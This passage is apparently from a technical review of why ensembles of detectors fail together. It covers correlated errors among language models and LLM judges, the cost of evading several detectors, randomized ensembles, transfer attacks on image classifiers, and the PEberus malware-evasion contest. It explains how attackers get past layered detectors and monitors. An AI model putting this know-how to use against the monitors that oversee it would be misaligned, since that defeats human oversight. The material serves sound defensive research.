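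Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. CAPA corrects for accuracy, so the trend is not just good models agreeing on correct answers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, which makes it more credible. One possible cause, based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that better models no longer fail on the easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are on the difficult ones. Errors in the answer keys may also contribute, because two good models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key would count as making the same mistake.

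Shared errors also affect models that check other models. In a study of 39 models and 8,707 questions, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this held after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge would have given the same wrong answer and so marks it as correct.

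These results are a good reason not to assume that detectors fail independently just because they come from different companies, but they don't measure how correlated detectors' failures are. The 60% figure from Helm is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that both are wrong. When there are only two possible verdicts, two detectors that are both wrong must give the same one, so the equivalent figure is always 100%. Two models that fail on the same questions but choose different wrong answers would look diverse on Kim and colleagues' measure, but as detectors they would miss the same attacks.

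The task also differs, since exam questions test knowledge and reasoning rather than detection. A detector's developer may train it on examples of attacks, set its threshold and give it other inputs, all of which can change where it fails. Nobody wrote the exam questions to make a particular model fail, whereas an attacker might find inputs that fool several models even if their ordinary errors were unrelated. Exam results therefore cannot replace tests of transfer, which check whether an input made to fool one model also fools another.

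Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish their models' answers to individual questions alongside the overall scores. Buyers of detectors similarly need each product's verdict on every attack in a common test set. If a buyer knows only that two products each have an advertised miss rate of 10%, the share of attacks that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

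## What an evader pays to pass several detectors

A joint failure rate covers a single attempt, but attackers can alter a detected input and try again, and they need only one version that passes. The protection from several detectors therefore depends on how hard that version is to find.

### Units of cost

An attacker can pay for evasion in several ways:

- Queries: inputs that the attacker submits to see the verdict.
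- Computation: machine time for producing altered versions and running copies of the detectors on them.
- Size of the change: how far the altered input differs from the original, for example in pixels or words.
- Lost function: harm that the altered input no longer does. A fraudulent e-mail without its request for payment may pass every filter, but it earns nothing.
- Risk of being noticed: alarms from failed attempts, which may lead the operator to investigate or to close an account.

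Adding a detector can increase one burden on an attacker without increasing the others. For example, an attacker who has copies of all the detectors must run one more program on each candidate, but makes no extra queries to the real system and triggers no extra alarms.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model the contest between an attacker and a classifier mathematically and subtract a penalty from the attacker's success. In one version, the penalty grows with the share of inputs that the attacker alters, which they use to represent a limit on queries. In the other, it grows with the average size of the alterations. Under either penalty, the attacker's best plan is to alter only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to be moved across it.

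### Overlapping blind regions

Call the set of inputs that a detector passes its blind region. Under the any-alarm rule, an altered input has to lie in the blind region of every member and still do harm. Let cᵢ be the cost of the cheapest harmful change that gets past member i alone, and C the cost of the cheapest one that gets past all the members. Then

C ≥ max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

because a change that gets past all the members also gets past the most demanding one.

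Suppose that an attacker can change only one property of an input, which starts at 0, and that the cost is the size of the change:

| Detector 1 passes | Detector 2 passes | Cost for 1 alone | Cost for 2 alone | Cost for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 50 or more | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 to 30, or 80 or more | 50 or more | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 to 10 | 50 or more | 5 | 50 | impossible |

In the first row, detector 2's blind region lies entirely inside detector 1's, so detector 1 adds nothing to the cost. The second row shows that the joint cost can exceed the sum of the separate costs. In the third row, the blind regions do not overlap, so the cost is infinite, at least for an attacker who can change nothing else.

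Real detectors all have to let harmless inputs through, so the sets of inputs they don't flag always overlap. The defender can only hope that the overlap contains no harmful inputs, or none that an attacker can reach with little effort. Experiments on attacks that transfer from one model to another can measure how often harmful inputs fall in the overlap.

### When costs multiply and when they add

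The number of trials an attacker needs to find an input that every detector passes depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose each of three detectors passes 1 in 100 of the attacker's altered versions. If the attacker sees only the joint verdict and the detectors' passes are independent, 1 version in 100 × 100 × 100 gets through, so the attacker should expect about 1,000,000 trials. If the attacker can test each detector alone, and each one looks at a separate part of the input, the attacker can solve the three parts one after another in about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 trials.

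The short search requires both conditions. If every detector looks at the whole input, seeing the separate verdicts doesn't help an attacker who draws a new candidate at random each time, because a single candidate must still pass all three. An attacker who keeps what worked and makes small changes will do better, unless the requirements conflict. If satisfying the second detector tends to set off the first again, the attacker loses progress, and the search will take more than 300 trials and may never succeed.

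Hiding the detectors' separate verdicts also protects less than it seems to. When the detectors examine separate parts of an input, an evader can make only one part suspicious, and the joint verdict then matches the verdict of the detector that examines that part. Error messages that name the failed check reveal the separate verdicts. A numerical score reveals even more, because it shows whether a change helped before any detector has passed the input.

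The figure of 1,000,000 also depends on independence. For two detectors that each pass 1% of candidates, the identity for failure correlation gives a joint pass rate of 0.0001 + 0.0099r, where r now describes the attacker's candidates rather than a test set. With r = 0, the attacker should expect to need 10,000 trials. With r = 0.1 this falls to about 920, and with r = 0.3 to about 330, little more than three times the 100 trials needed for one detector. A correlation that looks modest removes nearly all of the hundredfold increase that an independent second detector would give, because the joint pass rate under independence is so small.

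### Voting rules

If k alarms are enough to block an input, an attacker facing n detectors has to get past n − k + 1 of them. That means all of them under the any-alarm rule, but only two of three, or two of four, under the majority rule. With three independent detectors that each pass 1% of candidates, and only the joint verdict visible, the expected number of trials is:

| Rule | Members to get past | Expected trials |
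|---|---|---|
| One detector | the only one | 100 |
| Any-alarm | all three | 1,000,000 |
| Majority | any two | about 3,360 |
| All-must-alarm | any one | about 34 |

The majority rule still takes more effort to evade than a single detector, but it loses more than 99% of the effort that the any-alarm rule adds. The attacker can also choose which two of the three detectors to evade. If two of them work in much the same way, evading one may be nearly enough to evade both, and the third adds no effort, however different it is. The all-must-alarm rule takes less effort to evade than a single detector.

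### Splitting the evidence among members

In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) define the hardness of evasion as the smallest number of features that an attacker must modify to pass, averaged over attacks. In their model, an input has 300 features, each recording whether a certain trace of an attack is present. Each trace appears in 25% of attacks and 15% of legitimate inputs, independently of the others. A single detector counts the traces across all 300 features and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. In the ensemble, each member counts the traces in its own share of the features. Under the any-alarm rule, the attacker has to stop every member's alarm, so the total number of modifications is the sum of those needed for each member that raises one.

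Biggio and colleagues report that the single detector was more accurate when nobody tried to evade it, but easier to evade, and that adding members made the ensemble harder to evade. By a direct calculation from the same assumptions, however, the ensemble is easier to evade. If the single detector raises an alarm at 59 traces, it flags 1.7% of legitimate inputs. Three members with 100 features each need a threshold of 25 to have a similar combined false alarm rate, 1.8%. The average attack has 75 traces, so the attacker must remove 17 to pass the single detector. To pass the ensemble, the attacker can leave up to 24 in each member's share and has to remove only about 7 on average. The ensemble also misses about 10% of unaltered attacks, compared with about 1% for the single detector.

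This result occurs because false alarms add up under the any-alarm rule, so the three members together have to tolerate more traces than the single detector does, which leaves the attacker less to remove. Dividing a fixed set of evidence among several detectors can therefore make evasion easier, even though the attacker's effort adds up across members. Another detector is more likely to make evasion harder if it uses evidence the others lack.

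Ensembles can also spread the weight of the evidence across features. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds and raises an alarm at 5. If an attack has four features with weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the attacker can pass by removing the first. If each feature weighs 1.75, the total is the same, but the attacker has to remove two. Bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the data, and the random subspace method, which gives each member a random subset of the features, might both even out the weights. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested this idea on spam filters in *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010). In a companion paper, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), they claim only "some hints" that ensembles may be useful.

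### Random choice among detectors

An operator can also pick one detector at random for each input and use only its output. Even an attacker who knows every detector cannot know which one will be picked.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) give an example with two detectors in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. An attacker gains 5 by getting an input through. One change to the input costs 3 and gets past detector 1 only, while another costs 6 and gets past both. An attacker who knows that detector 1 will decide makes the first change, for a profit of 2. If the defender picks either detector at random with equal probability, the first change yields an average of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 and the second yields 5 − 6 = −1, so the attacker does better not to attack. Biggio and colleagues add that too much randomness can backfire, because a poor detector may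 be picked.

The example assumes a single attempt. If the attacker can resend the same altered input at no cost, and the system makes a new draw each time, the cheaper change will soon get through and the profit is 2 again. With both detectors running under the any-alarm rule, the attacker would need the change that costs 6 however often they tried. Random choice saves the operator computation and some false alarms, but protects less than using all the detectors at once.

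Pinot and colleagues gave random choice a more general justification. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and prove that it has no stable pair of fixed strategies. Once the defender adapts a classifier to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better when each faces the attack that is worst for it. In their illustration, an attacker can move eight points across a classifier's boundary. Retraining the classifier prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. With an even mixture of two classifiers, two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks.

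They then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first member had adversarial training, in which it learned from data that included images altered to fool it. The second learned from images altered to fool the first. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained classifier alone.

The improvement disappeared under a better test. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack in the original evaluation targeted a kind of average of the members, so the change it finds may fool none of them, even when another change of the same size would fool one. They designed an attack that accounts for each member individually. A pair of small networks had 61.1% accuracy under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, compared with 45.7%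 for a single network with adversarial training. The mixture was easier to fool than the single network on all four image datasets they used.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a random choice among three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network still classified about 87% of images correctly when the images had been altered to fool one of the others. The mixture's accuracy under attack was 43.4% by the old test and 14.9% by the new one. Because each network was equally likely to be chosen, an average of 14.9% means that a single change fooled all three on at least 55% of the images. Members can therefore have overlapping blind regions even when changes made to fool one rarely fool the others.

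A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random choice can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each of two members with a change of the permitted size. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same change. An even random choice then fails on

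½(η₁ + η₂ − D)

of inputs, and it beats the better member only if D is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. If the attacker can fool each member on the same 50% of inputs, and D is 20%, random choice fails on 40%. The any-alarm rule would fail on only the 30% where one change fools both.

The formula also shows why the 2020 mixture was a poor candidate. An attacker could fool its second member on every image and, in the retest with small networks, its first on about 54%. Random choice could have helped only if D had been more than 46%, which would have required that no single change could fool both members on the great majority of those 54%.

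With more members, the failure rate of a random choice cannot fall below the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where η₁ is the lowest individual rate, η₂ the next lowest, and so on. For five members that attackers can each fool on 58% of inputs, the limit is 11.6%. Dbouk and Shanbhag used this theory to train five small networks, starting from one that failed on 58.0% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Random choice among the five failed on 52.7%, which is a small part of the improvement the limit allows. They note that a large D is hard to achieve because attacks carry over between networks. Random choice did save computation, since it ran only one network per image. With four members, it scored about as well under attack as a different ensemble that ran all four of its networks on every image and averaged their outputs.

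### Secret members

Picking a detector at random hides only which one was picked, but an operator can also hide that a detector exists or how it is designed. In the model of Pinot and colleagues, an attacker who has to prepare an attack before knowing the classifier does strictly worse than one who can tailor the attack to it. This supports the idea that secrecy has value, though the proof does not establish how much.

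A secret member makes evasion harder and also makes the attempts more likely to be noticed. The attacker can work on the known detectors in private, but can test against the secret one only by submitting inputs. If the secret member passes 1 in 100 of the inputs that already get past the others, the attacker should expect about 99 alarms before the first success. Those alarms give the operator a chance to respond, so a secret member can also serve as a canary detector. This protection lasts only while the member stays secret. An attacker who learns that it is a product on general sale can buy a copy and test against it in private.

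Some defences combine secrecy and randomness by continually changing which classifiers decide. *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) reports that such a system raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 90–95% in network intrusion detection, and from 0% to about 85% for images. These figures need retesting with an attack designed for the changing ensemble, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did for the 2020 mixture.

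### Automated search

The time needed to evade the detectors depends on how long each trial takes as well as on the number of trials. If a person needs five minutes to alter and submit an input, 1,000,000 trials take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work, and 300 trials take 25 hours. A program that needs one second per trial finishes 1,000,000 in less than twelve days, or in under three hours on a hundred machines. A program that learns from its failures should also need fewer trials than one that guesses at random.

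An attacker who automates the search still faces query limits and the risk of being noticed. If the operator allows 1,000 queries a day, 1,000,000 trials take 2.7 years, while 300 fit into one day. If the operator closes an account after ten alarms, the longer search uses up about 100,000 accounts. But neither limit affects an attacker who has copies of the detectors. Multiplying the number of trials therefore protects best when outsiders cannot obtain the detectors and the operator watches for repeated failures. Query counts from a malware evasion contest show how far real searches were from random guessing.

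Defenders have also wrongly judged some searches infeasible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers tested it against attacks that covered a few of the possible resizing and padding patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% at worst. They dismissed an attack that covered many more patterns as "computationally impossible". The paper's own attack covered the whole range of patterns and got past the defence.

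The broadest of these tests for security software is *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), which ran 15 attack methods against 12 detectors and 8 defences, using data on malware, network traffic and spam. Combining models did not reliably make the detectors harder to evade, and attackers who adapted to a simple ensemble defence defeated it easily. *CARE* reports better results from training detectors against a weighted mixture of attacks, with the weights chosen to make the detectors as robust as possible. Zhang and colleagues devised both this training method and the adaptive attacks it withstood.

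## Attacks that carry over from one model to another

An input that an attacker alters to fool one detector may also fool others the attacker never worked on. The more often this happens, the more the detectors' blind regions overlap where attackers can reach them. Most research on such transfer uses image classifiers, because researchers can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer. Attackers also have unusual freedom with images, since every pixel can change a little without spoiling the picture, whereas many changes to a program break it.

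*TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train ensembles, defines transfer to exclude ordinary mistakes. An altered image transfers from model F to model G if both models classify the original correctly but misclassify the version made to fool F. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, both models must give that answer.

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks seeking a particular wrong answer transfer less often than attacks that accept any wrong answer. Two models that misclassify the same altered image may well disagree about what it shows. This helps ensembles of image classifiers, because scattered wrong answers may fail to outvote the right one. Detectors don't get this benefit because all those that miss a harmful input give the same wrong verdict, so the higher transfer rates, for attacks that accept any wrong answer,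 apply to them.

Transfer also helps attackers who cannot inspect their target. They can train a substitute model, alter inputs until the substitute fails, and submit those inputs to the real system. Liu and colleagues mention that such an attack defeated machine-learning services from Amazon, Google and MetaMind. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, found that images made to fool a whole ensemble transferred better than images made to fool one model. This weakens the protection from a secret detector, because an attacker who has fooled all the known detectors has a better chance of fooling the secret one too.

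### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that models learn the same fragile patterns. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adopts this explanation from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. Photographs contain patterns that mean nothing to a person but are correlated with the correct class. Networks use them because they improve accuracy, but a faint change to the image can erase a pattern or replace it with one associated with another class. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained independently on the same data tend to learn similar patterns, so the same change can mislead them all. Training networks separately therefore does not ensure that they fail independently, just as writing programs separately did not in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

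Shared training data makes transfer more likely. In Meng, Su and colleagues' *ATHENA* (2020), attacks built on substitute models transferred better as the substitutes were trained on more of the target's outputs. The kind of model also matters. Liu and colleagues note that transfer is weaker between models of different kinds, such as a neural network and a decision tree, than between two neural networks. Operators therefore have some reason to mix kinds of model as well as training sets.

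Another explanation concerns the direction in which each model is easiest to mislead. A model's loss ℓ(x) is a number that grows as its answer to input x gets worse. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ(x), points in the direction in which a small change to x raises the loss fastest. The gradient similarity of models F and G at x is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

S = (∇ℓ_F(x) · ∇ℓ_G(x)) / (|∇ℓ_F(x)| |∇ℓ_G(x)|).

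The cosine similarity between two models' loss gradients is 1 if the same small change to the input raises both losses fastest, 0 if the gradients are at right angles, and −1 if the change that raises one model's loss fastest lowers the other's fastest.

For a very small change, geometry gives the effect on each model. A change aimed at F raises G's loss by S times as much as a change of the same size aimed at G would. An attacker who can see both models can instead choose a direction halfway between the two gradients, and each loss then rises by √((1 + S)/2) of its maximum:

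| Gradient similarity S | Effect on G of a change aimed at F | Effect on each model of a change aimed at both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| −0.5 | −50% | 50% |
| −1 | −100% | 0% |

When two models' gradients are at right angles, a small attack on one doesn't transfer to the other. An attack on both at once is still 71% as strong against each model as an attack on that model alone, and the attacker can make up the difference with a change about 1.4 times as large. For n models whose gradients are all at right angles, the factor is √n, which is 1.7 for three models and 4.7 for 22. A set of models can therefore block almost all transfer from one to another and still give little protection against someone who attacks them all together.

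### Three published detectors combined

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combined defences as adaptive white-box attackers, searching for the smallest change that would get an image past each one. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which ran from 0 to 1.

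For one of these defences, He and colleagues combined three detectors of altered images that other researchers had published separately:

- Gong and colleagues' detector is a second classifier that learned to tell altered images from originals.
- Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same, but it reads the inner layers of the network it protects instead of the image.
- Feinman and colleagues' detector looks at the network's last hidden layer and estimates how typical the image is of ordinary ones.

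The test used CIFAR-10 images and the any-alarm rule, so the attacker had to make the protected network err without triggering any of the three detectors. This took a change of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed without detectors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 0.18 typically shifts each by about 0.3% of its range, which nobody would notice. Evading the strongest detector alone took almost as large a change as evading all three, so most of the increase came from that detector.

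He and colleagues suspected that transfer was making the attacker's job easier. To check, they made attacks against each detector alone and counted how often these also fooled the others:

| Attack made to pass | Also passes Gong | Also passes Metzen | Also passes Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | |

Feinman's detector works on a different principle from the other two, but it stops almost none of the attacks that get past either of them. An operator who judged diversity by how the detectors work would have chosen it as the best addition.

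Transfer explains only part of the result. An attack made for Metzen's detector gets past Gong's about half the time, and one made for Feinman's gets past each of the others only about a fifth of the time. An attacker who had to rely on transfer would often fail. The attacker in the main test could target all three detectors at once, so the low transfer rates were little obstacle.

The test also doesn't show how much three detectors would achieve together if each were hard to evade alone. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that each of the three tested detectors made evasion only slightly harder, and He et al. showed that combining them did not make up for this weakness.

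The other two defences had parts that their designers meant to complement each other. Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much, so it directly uses the disagreement claim. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, but the attacker in their test did not know about the defence. An attack by He and colleagues got past it with every image they tried.

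On handwritten digits, evading colour reduction and an added check together took a change 23% larger than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller change, 0.60 compared with 0.95 for colour reduction alone. Each figure is the smallest change the search found, which can be well above the smallest that exists. This more plausibly explains the CIFAR-10 result, since adding a check is unlikely to have made evasion easier.

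The remaining defence combined a general digit classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. On handwritten digits, fooling it required a change of 2.50, 81% larger than for a single network but only about half the 4.76 required for feature squeezing. For every altered image, the general classifier and all the relevant specialists gave the same wrong digit, which He and colleagues had picked at random.

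### Many weak defences

Meng and colleagues accept that small sets of weak defences are easy to get past, but claim that large and diverse ones are strong. Each member of *ATHENA* is a classifier trained on images transformed in its own way, for instance by rotating, shifting or compressing them. The ensemble takes a majority vote or averages the members' outputs. Meng and colleagues built 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 results depend heavily on what the attacker knows:

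| Attacker | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 22 | In one typical test, the ensemble misclassifies 35% of altered images, compared with 52% for a random member and 50% for one network with adversarial training |
| Black-box, using a substitute model | 12 | With changes of moderate size, 60% of attacks transfer, compared with 72% against an undefended network |
| Black-box, with 100 to 5,000 queries | 12 | The attacker needs changes about 1.4 to 16 times as large as against an undefended network |
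| White-box | 22 | 7% of altered images succeed under a tight limit on the size of the change, and 72% under the loosest |

The ensemble did well against attackers who ignored it and against those who could only submit queries, but much less well against attacks transferred from a substitute model. Meng and colleagues expected adding members to help against these transferred attacks, but did not test this.

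They also argue that white-box attacks were too slow and too easy to notice. The most effective altered images took 34 seconds each to produce, 170 times as long as those from an attacker unaware of the defence, but a single machine could make a thousand of them in under ten hours. The images were visibly distorted. In a similar test on handwritten digits, an additional detector adapted from Feinman's caught 90% of the attacks, which were not designed to evade it. In He and colleagues' test, Feinman's detector had missed more than 90% of the attacks designed to evade either of the other detectors.

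The white-box figures may also be too favourable to the defence. Meng and colleagues built this attack from a fast one-step method to save time. He and colleagues warn that this method can fail where slower ones succeed, so a better attack might fool the ensemble more often or with less distortion. Meng and colleagues also ran a second attack that optimised against many members at once, and its success rose with the number of members it could access.

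*ATHENA* compares ensembles that mix different types of transformation with ensembles that use only rotations or only shifts, and this is its best evidence that diversity itself helps. Against several standard attacks, the mixed ensembles made the fewest errors in most cases, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. Different transformations disrupt different attacks, so a varied set is more likely to include some that disrupt a given attack. However, an attacker who knows the whole set can look for a change to the input that still works after most of the transformations.

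### Training members to differ

A designer can reward diversity among ensemble members during training rather than leave it to chance. Researchers proposed four methods for doing this between 2019 and 2021, using different definitions of diversity.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained ensemble members to favour different wrong answers. For each training image, the method leaves out the probability that a member gives to the correct class and scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. It rewards the squared volume that the members' vectors span. For two members, this is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong answer gets probability from both. A further term keeps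 the ensemble from giving the correct class so much probability that almost none is left for the wrong answers.

Pang and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks. Under one standard attack, accuracy rose from 23% to 48%, and when the attack was allowed to change the images twice as much, it rose from 7% to 30%. Attacks made against one member were also less likely to fool the others. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%, though each member alone became slightly less accurate. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was much smaller, from 27% to 32% in one test.

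This method cannot work for detectors that give only two verdicts, because with a single wrong answer every member's vector is the same.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's method does suit detectors, since it penalises gradient similarity. It adds

log Σ exp(S_ab)

to the training loss, where the sum covers every pair of members a and b. The largest similarity counts most, so training concentrates on the pair that is most alike. Ideally the gradients would point in opposite directions, but only two models can achieve this. Among n models, the average similarity cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three and −0.25 for five. Even if all three pairs in a three-member ensemble reach −0.5, a small change can still raise two of the three losses at half strength, and fooling two members is enough to defeat a majority vote.

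Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that their defense resists black-box transfer attacks. Their attacker knew the training data and the design of the networks but not their parameters, and trained a substitute ensemble of five networks. Under the most effective attack on a CIFAR-10 ensemble, the defense raised accuracy from 9% to 50%. When the changes to the images were three times as large, it raised accuracy only from 3% to 12%. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 84%.

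According to Yang and colleagues, neither method does much to reduce the weaknesses that members share, because diverse wrong answers and diverse gradients are poor stand-ins for diverse weaknesses. *DVERGE* penalises shared weaknesses directly. For example, its algorithm slightly alters a picture of a ship until one member's inner layers respond as they would to a dog, then trains the other members to classify the altered picture as a ship. Each member takes a turn as the one misled, so each learns to resist what misleads the others.

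Each member may keep its own fragile patterns as long as the others do not share them, which helps preserve accuracy on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues report that attacks almost stopped transferring between members, and that resistance to black-box transfer improved with every member they added. Each member is still easy to fool on its own, so they combined *DVERGE* with adversarial training when they also wanted resistance to white-box attacks.

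*TRS* explains why different gradients are not enough. A gradient describes a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and it may point elsewhere a short distance away. Let β be the fastest rate at which a model's gradient changes as the input changes. A small β means that the model is smooth. For a change δ of size ε, a standard inequality gives

ℓ_G(x + δ) ≤ ℓ_G(x) + ∇ℓ_G(x) · δ + ½βε².

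If the attacker aims δ along F's gradient and the two gradients are at right angles, the middle term is zero. G's loss can still rise by as much as ½βε², which may be enough to fool G if β is large. In the extreme case, two models can have nearly the same boundary between classes while having gradients at right angles almost everywhere. The *TRS* training method therefore penalises both gradient similarity and lack of smoothness.

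*TRS* also proves limits on transfer. For attacks that seek a particular wrong answer, the probability of transfer is at least about

C − k√(1 − S_min),

where S_min is the lowest gradient similarity at any input. The positive numbers C and k depend on how often the attack fools F, how often the models err on ordinary inputs, the size of the change and the models' smoothness. With C = 0.9 and k = 1.4, for example, at least 46% of attacks would transfer at a similarity of 0.9, but the formula would guarantee no transfer at all below about 0.59. This lower limit shows when an ensemble must be vulnerable. A separate upper limit protects the defender, since it keeps transfer low between smooth models with gradients at right angles.

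In its own experiments, *TRS* outperformed six other ensemble methods against eight white-box attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The proven limits apply only to inputs made to fool one member and then tried on another, so they do not cover white-box attacks, which can target all the members from the start.

### Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 published defences with white-box attacks that they designed for each one. Three of the defences were ensembles, which they chose as apparently the strongest of their type. All the figures are for CIFAR-10:

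| Ensemble | How the members differ | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' method | They favour different wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a slightly different task | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | They calculate with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, both tests allowed changes of the same size. The EMPIR re-test allowed changes only about a third as large as the original test did, but the ensemble still did far worse.

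The original tests missed attacks that worked. Pang and colleagues had stopped their search after ten steps, before it found the most damaging changes. A longer, better-tuned version of the same attack cut accuracy from 48% to 7%, and adding a different type of attack brought it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues had been suspicious because the ensemble's published results were better than those of a leading network with adversarial training. They also point out that several attacks in the original paper were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. A long list of attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, including the eight used in the *TRS* experiments. An attack tailored to *TRS* by someone other than its designers would be a better test.

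The zero is compatible with Pang and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred less between members. Changes made for one member may rarely work on the others even though some other change works on all of them, as with Dbouk and Shanbhag's three networks.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the robustness claims made for these ensembles were unjustified, not that diversity is worthless. Resistance to transfer can still protect an operator whose detectors outsiders cannot obtain, but it helps much less if an attacker can buy them.

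## Results from malware detection

Attackers have less freedom with malware than with images, because the altered program must still run. Most detectors also turn each file into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests or how often each byte value occurs. An attacker who works out which feature values would evade detection still has to build a working program with those values. Adding content is generally easier than removing it, since a program can carry material it never uses.

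Malware detectors can use different kinds of evidence. Static analysis reads a file's structure and code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records its behaviour. An online service can also compare each file with earlier submissions. An attacker who disguises a program's code without changing what it does may evade a static detector but not a dynamic one.

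### PEberus and the Microsoft contest

Microsoft's 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition invited outside attackers to evade malware detectors for Windows. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe their winning defence, PEberus. The rules required each defence to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and decide within five seconds. Because of the time limit, Quiring and colleagues used no dynamic analysis. PEberus has ten members:

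| Members | What they examine | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three structural checks | Filled gaps, an oversized appended part or duplicate sections in the file | To catch padding that the program never uses |
| Four decision-tree models | Features from Ember, a public data set covering over a million Windows programs | To detect malware in general, with different features or training years in each model |
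| One monotonic model | Counts of short byte patterns | To resist added harmless content |
| One set of signature rules | Traces of well-known malware families | To catch known malware directly |
| One query-history check | Similarity to files that PEberus has already judged malicious | To catch repeated small changes to one file |

PEberus blocks a file if any member raises an alarm, so it can include specialised members that would be poor detectors alone. In the monotonic model, for example, a higher count of any pattern can only raise the score, so an attacker cannot lower it by adding harmless content. Monotonic models generally detect less malware than others, but under the any-alarm rule a weak member can harm the ensemble only by raising false alarms.

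Those false alarms limited the query-history check, which stores only files that PEberus has judged malicious and raises an alarm when a later file is too similar to one of them. Quiring and colleagues considered storing every submission, which could also have exposed attackers who probe PEberus with files it judges harmless. They decided against it because the organisers might repeatedly submit similar harmless files to test the false-alarm rate, and the alarms could have pushed PEberus over the 1% limit.

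Five attackers altered 50 malicious programs to try to get them past PEberus and two other defences. The attackers saw only whether each defence judged a file malicious or harmless, and the organisers ran the altered programs to confirm they still worked. PEberus had a relative evasion rate of 23%, compared with 58% for team needforspeed's entry and 94% for a baseline built on Ember.

The relative evasion rate is the share of all confirmed attack files, pooled across attackers, that got past a given defence. The organisers checked whether a file evaded any of the three defences before testing whether it worked, so the pool seems to leave out files that all three blocked. The rate can therefore be used to rank the defences, but it is not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

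Success rates also varied widely around the 23% average. The needforspeed team, which also competed as an attacker, got all 50 programs past PEberus by hiding their harmful content from static analysis. Another attacker's method worked on 18% of the programs, and an automated search that added harmless content worked on none. The ten members used different features, but none could read the hidden content, so their blind regions overlapped there. Anyone who copied needforspeed's method could expect a success rate far above 23%. Quiring and colleagues suggest adding dynamic analysis, which would supply evidence that all ten members lack.

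The needforspeed team needed 741 queries, or about 15 per program, compared with about 1,000,000 in the example of a random search past three independent detectors. The team saved queries by testing its files on its own models first, which also left the query-history check with few queries to examine.

### What the contest cannot separate

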